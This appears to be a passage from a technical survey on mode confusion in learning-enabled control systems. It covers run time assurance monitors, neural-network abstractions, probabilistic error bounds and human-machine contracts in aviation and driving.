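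The most important rules are often those of a safety monitor. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe run time assurance, in which a monitor watches an unverified controller and replaces or modifies its commands when they would become dangerous. In the Simplex version, the monitor switches to a backup controller. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends it for the same reason.

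The switch to the backup is an indirect mode transition, and its timing can be hard to predict. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, a vehicle approaches a wall and can slow down by at most one unit of speed per unit of time. The monitor has to switch to the backup by the time the remaining distance is *v*² / 2. This distance grows with the square of the speed, as it does in altitude capture, so an operator who has learned where to expect the switch at one speed will be surprised when it happens farther from the wall at a higher speed.

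The way control returns to the learned controller matters too.

| Design | What happens near the safety limit | When the learned controller regains full control | What the operator may get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlatched switch | The backup takes over | As soon as the danger condition ends | Which controller is active, if control passes back and forth quickly |
| Latched switch | The backup takes over | When a separate release condition is met, such as a reset by a person | Whether the learned controller is active again |
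| Filter | The monitor makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the system safe | When its commands no longer need changing | Whether the learned controller has been asking for something unsafe |

The filter gives the smoothest ride, so it may also be the hardest to notice. A supervisor could watch for an hour while the filter corrected a failing network and conclude that the network was driving well.

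The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 shows how designers can make such a switch acceptable. It contains no machine learning, and the unverified controller it monitors is the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up at less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It must notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and let the pilot interrupt it. The system always performs the same familiar manoeuvre, and only after an alert pilot would already have acted. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots viewed the system more favourably because the manoeuvre was familiar.

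A learned backup would lose this advantage. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network. The paper proves that the architecture prevents collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands. But the proof does not require the backup's behavior to be predictable to a pilot.

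Adding layers of protection creates more modes for an operator to confuse. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation behind another. A filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. The test aircraft also has safety trips that switch off the experimental controls, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. A trip can switch off the filter along with the network, so a safety pilot who assumes that collision avoidance still works after a trip could be wrong.

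Engineers have flown monitors like these, and researchers have searched hand-written mode logic for confusion since the 1990s. These studies of run time assurance do not check the monitor against a formal operator model, so combining the two is still a proposal, though it needs no new technique. Its main weakness is that it misses silent failures. If the network follows the wrong line on the road and the monitor does not detect the mistake, the mode stays "on" throughout and the search finds nothing.

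### Replacing the network with a finite abstraction

To include the network's behaviour, an analyst can divide its possible inputs into a finite number of regions and calculate which outputs it could give in each. This produces a state machine that a model checker can search. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers whose inputs already fall into a finite set of regions, which avoids much of the difficulty of calculating bounds inside a network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) instead approximates the network with a set of linear models, each valid in one region. This finite approximation allows conclusions about a system that runs indefinitely, and the paper reports a promising verifiable region for a controller that uses a camera.

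Like the rough aircraft model used for the Tarom incident, these abstractions are over-approximations, so they allow impossible behaviour. Some of it comes from the "box" that the 2026 method draws around the reachable states, which gives each variable its own range. If a car is fast only when it is far from a junction, a box that covers all its speeds and distances will also contain a fast car close to the junction.

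This changes what an error state means. Suppose that, in the earlier transmission example, a trained network now chooses the gear when the driver pushes the lever up from low. The display shows one of four torque bands, and the handbook lists the gear to expect in each.

| Torque band | Gears the abstraction allows | Gear the driver expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Medium | Medium | No error |
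| Second | Medium or high | Medium | Possible error |
| Third | High | Medium | Definite error, if the transmission can reach this band |
| Highest | High | High | No error |

In the second band, the network may actually select high gear for some torques, or the calculation may be too coarse to rule it out. The analyst can test the network on individual torques. If the tests find a reachable torque that leads to high gear, the error is definite. Otherwise, the analyst divides the band and calculates again. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same cycle for networks alone. When a coarse model produces a counterexample that the original network does not have, the verifier refines the model and repeats the query.

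The third band needs care too, because the search may also have overestimated which bands the transmission can reach. Only a replay on the real system, or on a faithful simulation of it, can show whether the search's result is correct.

Telling the driver to expect either gear would remove possible errors, but each such change moves the driver closer to the operator who expects anything. The published work on these abstractions aims to keep the controlled system safe, so an analyst would have to add an operator model, as in the table.

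### Bounding the probability of a mismatch

If some errors are unavoidable, the analyst can ask how often they occur. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced TaxiNet and its camera with a table of how often the network gives each answer. They counted its answers on 11,108 test images for which they knew the aircraft's true position. For the angle to the centre line, simplified to three states, the counts give these proportions:

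| True state | Network says 0 | Network says 1 | Network says 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Using this table and simple models of the aircraft and its controller, the model checker PRISM can calculate the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees from it. The size of the table depends on the number of possible outputs, not on the size of the network, so the method could handle a much larger network.

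The proportions in the table are estimates. The zero, for example, comes from 2,101 images, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, assuming that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see in use and that these conditions don't change.

The independence assumption affects the analysis of the safety check, which rejects images on which the network is more likely to be wrong. The check accepted 82.1% of the test images, and after a rejection the system takes another picture. If each picture has a separate 17.9% chance of rejection, three rejections in a row happen about once in 174 attempts. In fog, the second and third pictures will probably be rejected for the same reason as the first, so three rejections in a row would be more common than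 this estimate.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, deal with changing conditions by giving each probability a range instead of a single value and calculating the worst case within those ranges. They then use data from the new environment to estimate how likely it is that the system still falls inside the ranges. The result might be 95% confidence that the chance of a safe run is at least 99%. If the surroundings have changed too much, the confidence falls. They tested the method on an artificial route-following task and on a simulated car that has to rock its way up a hill.

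Both studies compare the network's estimate with the world. Mode confusion requires a second comparison, between the operator's belief and the mode:

> P(mismatch) = the sum, over all modes *m*, of P(*m*) × P(the operator's belief is in the wrong task class, given *m*)

The first factor could come from an analysis like Păsăreanu and colleagues'. The second is harder to find. Wang and Pinto report that formal models of human operators generally don't support probability and uncertainty, although a few studies have calculated the probability of failures caused by human error. Learned models of people might supply some of the numbers. For example, the network in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) predicts whether and how soon a driver will take over.

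### A calculation for silent dropouts

Invented figures show how such a bound would work. Suppose lane keeping drops out silently 0.2 times an hour, and the driver takes 15 seconds on average to notice. Until then, the driver believes the car is steering itself, which is mode confusion. Suppose also that two situations an hour require steering. The rate at which one of them falls within an unnoticed dropout is:

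> 0.2 × (15 / 3,600) × 2 = 1/600 per hour

The driver spends an average of three seconds per hour mistaken, and meets one unprotected situation every 600 hours. If a clear alert cuts the 15 seconds to 2, the driver meets one every 4,500 hours.

The multiplication is valid only if dropouts and difficult situations occur independently. They probably don't, because worn markings, roadworks and heavy rain can interfere with the camera and require careful steering. The next table keeps the average rates the same and changes only the timing of the dropouts.

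| When dropouts happen | Hours per unprotected situation, noticed after 15 seconds | Noticed after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of difficult situations | 600 | 4,500 |
| 80% of dropouts and 80% of situations fall in the same 10% of driving time | 93 | 698 |
| One dropout in 20 begins just as a situation arises, with less than 2 seconds to act | 86 | 98 |

In the middle row, the alert still makes the driver 7.5 times safer, but the car with the alert is hardly safer than the independent calculation predicted for the car without one. In the last row, the alert barely helps, because most of the remaining danger comes from dropouts that leave too little time to respond. A test that measured only the average dropout rate and the average noticing time would give the same results for all three cars.

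Noticing times may also cluster. In Wang and colleagues' simulator study, drivers were much less likely to take over at night, when a camera may also work less well.

A clear alert also requires the car to detect that it has lost the lane. If a monitor catches 90% of dropouts and drivers notice the rest after 15 seconds, the average time to notice is 3.3 seconds, which gives one unprotected situation per 2,700 hours, assuming independence. But drivers who rely on the alert may watch the road less. If they take a minute to notice the dropouts it misses, the rate rises to one per 1,150 hours or so. A more sensitive monitor would risk more false alarms, and one pilot in the F-16 programme thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

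### Contracts for the pilot and the machine

Another approach is assume-guarantee reasoning with requirements for the person, as well as for the machine, written into the model.

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, applied formal analysis to a program that assists the pilot of an air taxi. Tall buildings can make satellite positioning unreliable, so the program compares it with a laser scanner and an inertial sensor. If one sensor disagrees with the others, the program alerts the pilot, who accepts or rejects its judgement. The researchers described the components in AADL, a standard language for the structure of embedded systems. They then used the AGREE tool to check whether the requirements on the components imply the requirements on the whole system.

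They wrote a "requirement" that the pilot answer every message about an unreliable sensor, using the same notation as for the program's requirements. They put the word in quotation marks because an engineer can't impose a specification on a person. The interface can enforce some expectations, for example by greying out the command to abort a landing when the aircraft is not landing. Training has to cover the rest, and simulator tests can show whether pilots meet them.

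The proof about the team does not show whether the program meets its own requirements. To check this, the researchers translated the program into a model checker's language, though some properties only approximated the originals. Formal checks and simulation together uncovered nine errors. For example, the program could recommend a replacement sensor without checking that the replacement was reliable. Another error was in the pilot's requirements, which had the pilot choose a landing site one time step too late.

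*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, January 2025) extended this work to a program that learns when each pilot wants to be warned. The program sorts sensor errors into four ranges. It never gives an alert in the normal range and always gives one in the most serious, the safety range. In the two ranges between them, a pilot makes similar alerts more likely by accepting an alert and less likely by rejecting it.

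The main requirements in the formal model are:

- **On the program:** it must not judge a sensor unreliable when the error is in the normal range, and must do so when the error is in the safety range.
- **On the pilot:** the pilot answers an alert within a set time.
- **On both together:** if an unreliable sensor is in use, then the pilot rejected the alert, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available at the previous step.

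The joint requirement depends on the pilot responding. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested this by modeling a silent pilot with AMASE, a safety-analysis tool. AMASE found a two-step counterexample. In the first step, the program classifies the active sensor as unreliable while a reliable one is available, and the pilot does not respond. In the second, the unreliable sensor is still in use, and none of the three exceptions applies.

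The program can switch sensors by itself if the pilot does not answer within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. This handles the case where the pilot does not respond, but it adds an indirect mode transition. A pilot who looks up after six seconds and rejects the alert may believe the old sensor is still in use. The paper does not report repeating the AMASE check with the automatic switch. The requirement as written would still fail during the five seconds, unless a single time step covered the whole wait.

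The formal model also leaves out how each answer changes later alerts, although it covers the exchange of alerts and answers from which the program learns. Such changes could cause a new kind of confusion. Silence in the second range might at first mean that the sensors agree, but later mean that the program has learned not to mention a disagreement. A pilot who rejects one alert because they are busy may not realise that this also makes future alerts less likely, which is an unintended side effect in Leveson's sense.

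The interface deals with this by displaying what the program has learned. A bar for each sensor is red in the ranges that will trigger an alert and green in those that will not. In Degani and Heymann's terms, this puts the hidden state on the display. The experiments show that the program can learn fixed preferences from a scripted pilot's answers. They did not involve human pilots, so it is unknown whether pilots would read and understand the display.

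The design allows a stronger check. Learning affects only two ranges for each of three sensors, and in each range the program learns whether to give an alert. A model checker could easily search all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of learned settings. Designers who limit learning in this way can check every version of a system in advance, but nobody could list all the behaviours that retraining might give TaxiNet.

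Contracts that advance in fixed steps also assume that the person and the machine keep pace with each other. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) proposes a method for finding failures in systems where the human and the machine make decisions in separate loops, possibly at very different speeds. The method could help an analyst choose which late or missing responses to test.

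### Checking old beliefs against updated software

After a software update, a driver is like a pilot who has changed aircraft, but usually receives no conversion training. For such pilots, Rushby proposed checking the old operator model against the new aircraft, and the same check works for drivers after an update.

Suppose that turning a car's steering wheel switches lane keeping off until the driver presses a button. After an update, lane keeping comes back on by itself one second after the driver stops turning. If the display does not show this, the search finds an error state in which lane keeping is on and the driver believes it is off. If the display does show it, the search finds a blocking state, because the old operator model has no rule for lane keeping turning itself back on. The manufacturer could explain each such case to drivers before the update, or change the update to avoid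 it.

Safety monitors make this check easier to overlook. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one advantage of run time assurance is that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. The monitor's guarantee still holds after such a change, but the driver's expectations of the car may no longer be correct. A retrained network might take a familiar bend faster, so that the monitor now brakes where the car used to steer through smoothly. This would surprise the driver even though the car stays within its safety limits.

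Existing tools could already run this comparison on hand-written rules, but an analyst would have to compare the network's behaviour statistically. Peper and colleagues' final step might work for this, with data from the updated car replacing data from a new environment. It would estimate the probability that the new version still falls within the ranges measured for the old one. They have tested it only on changes in the surroundings, and a car that stayed within those ranges could still behave differently on a bend its owner drives every day.
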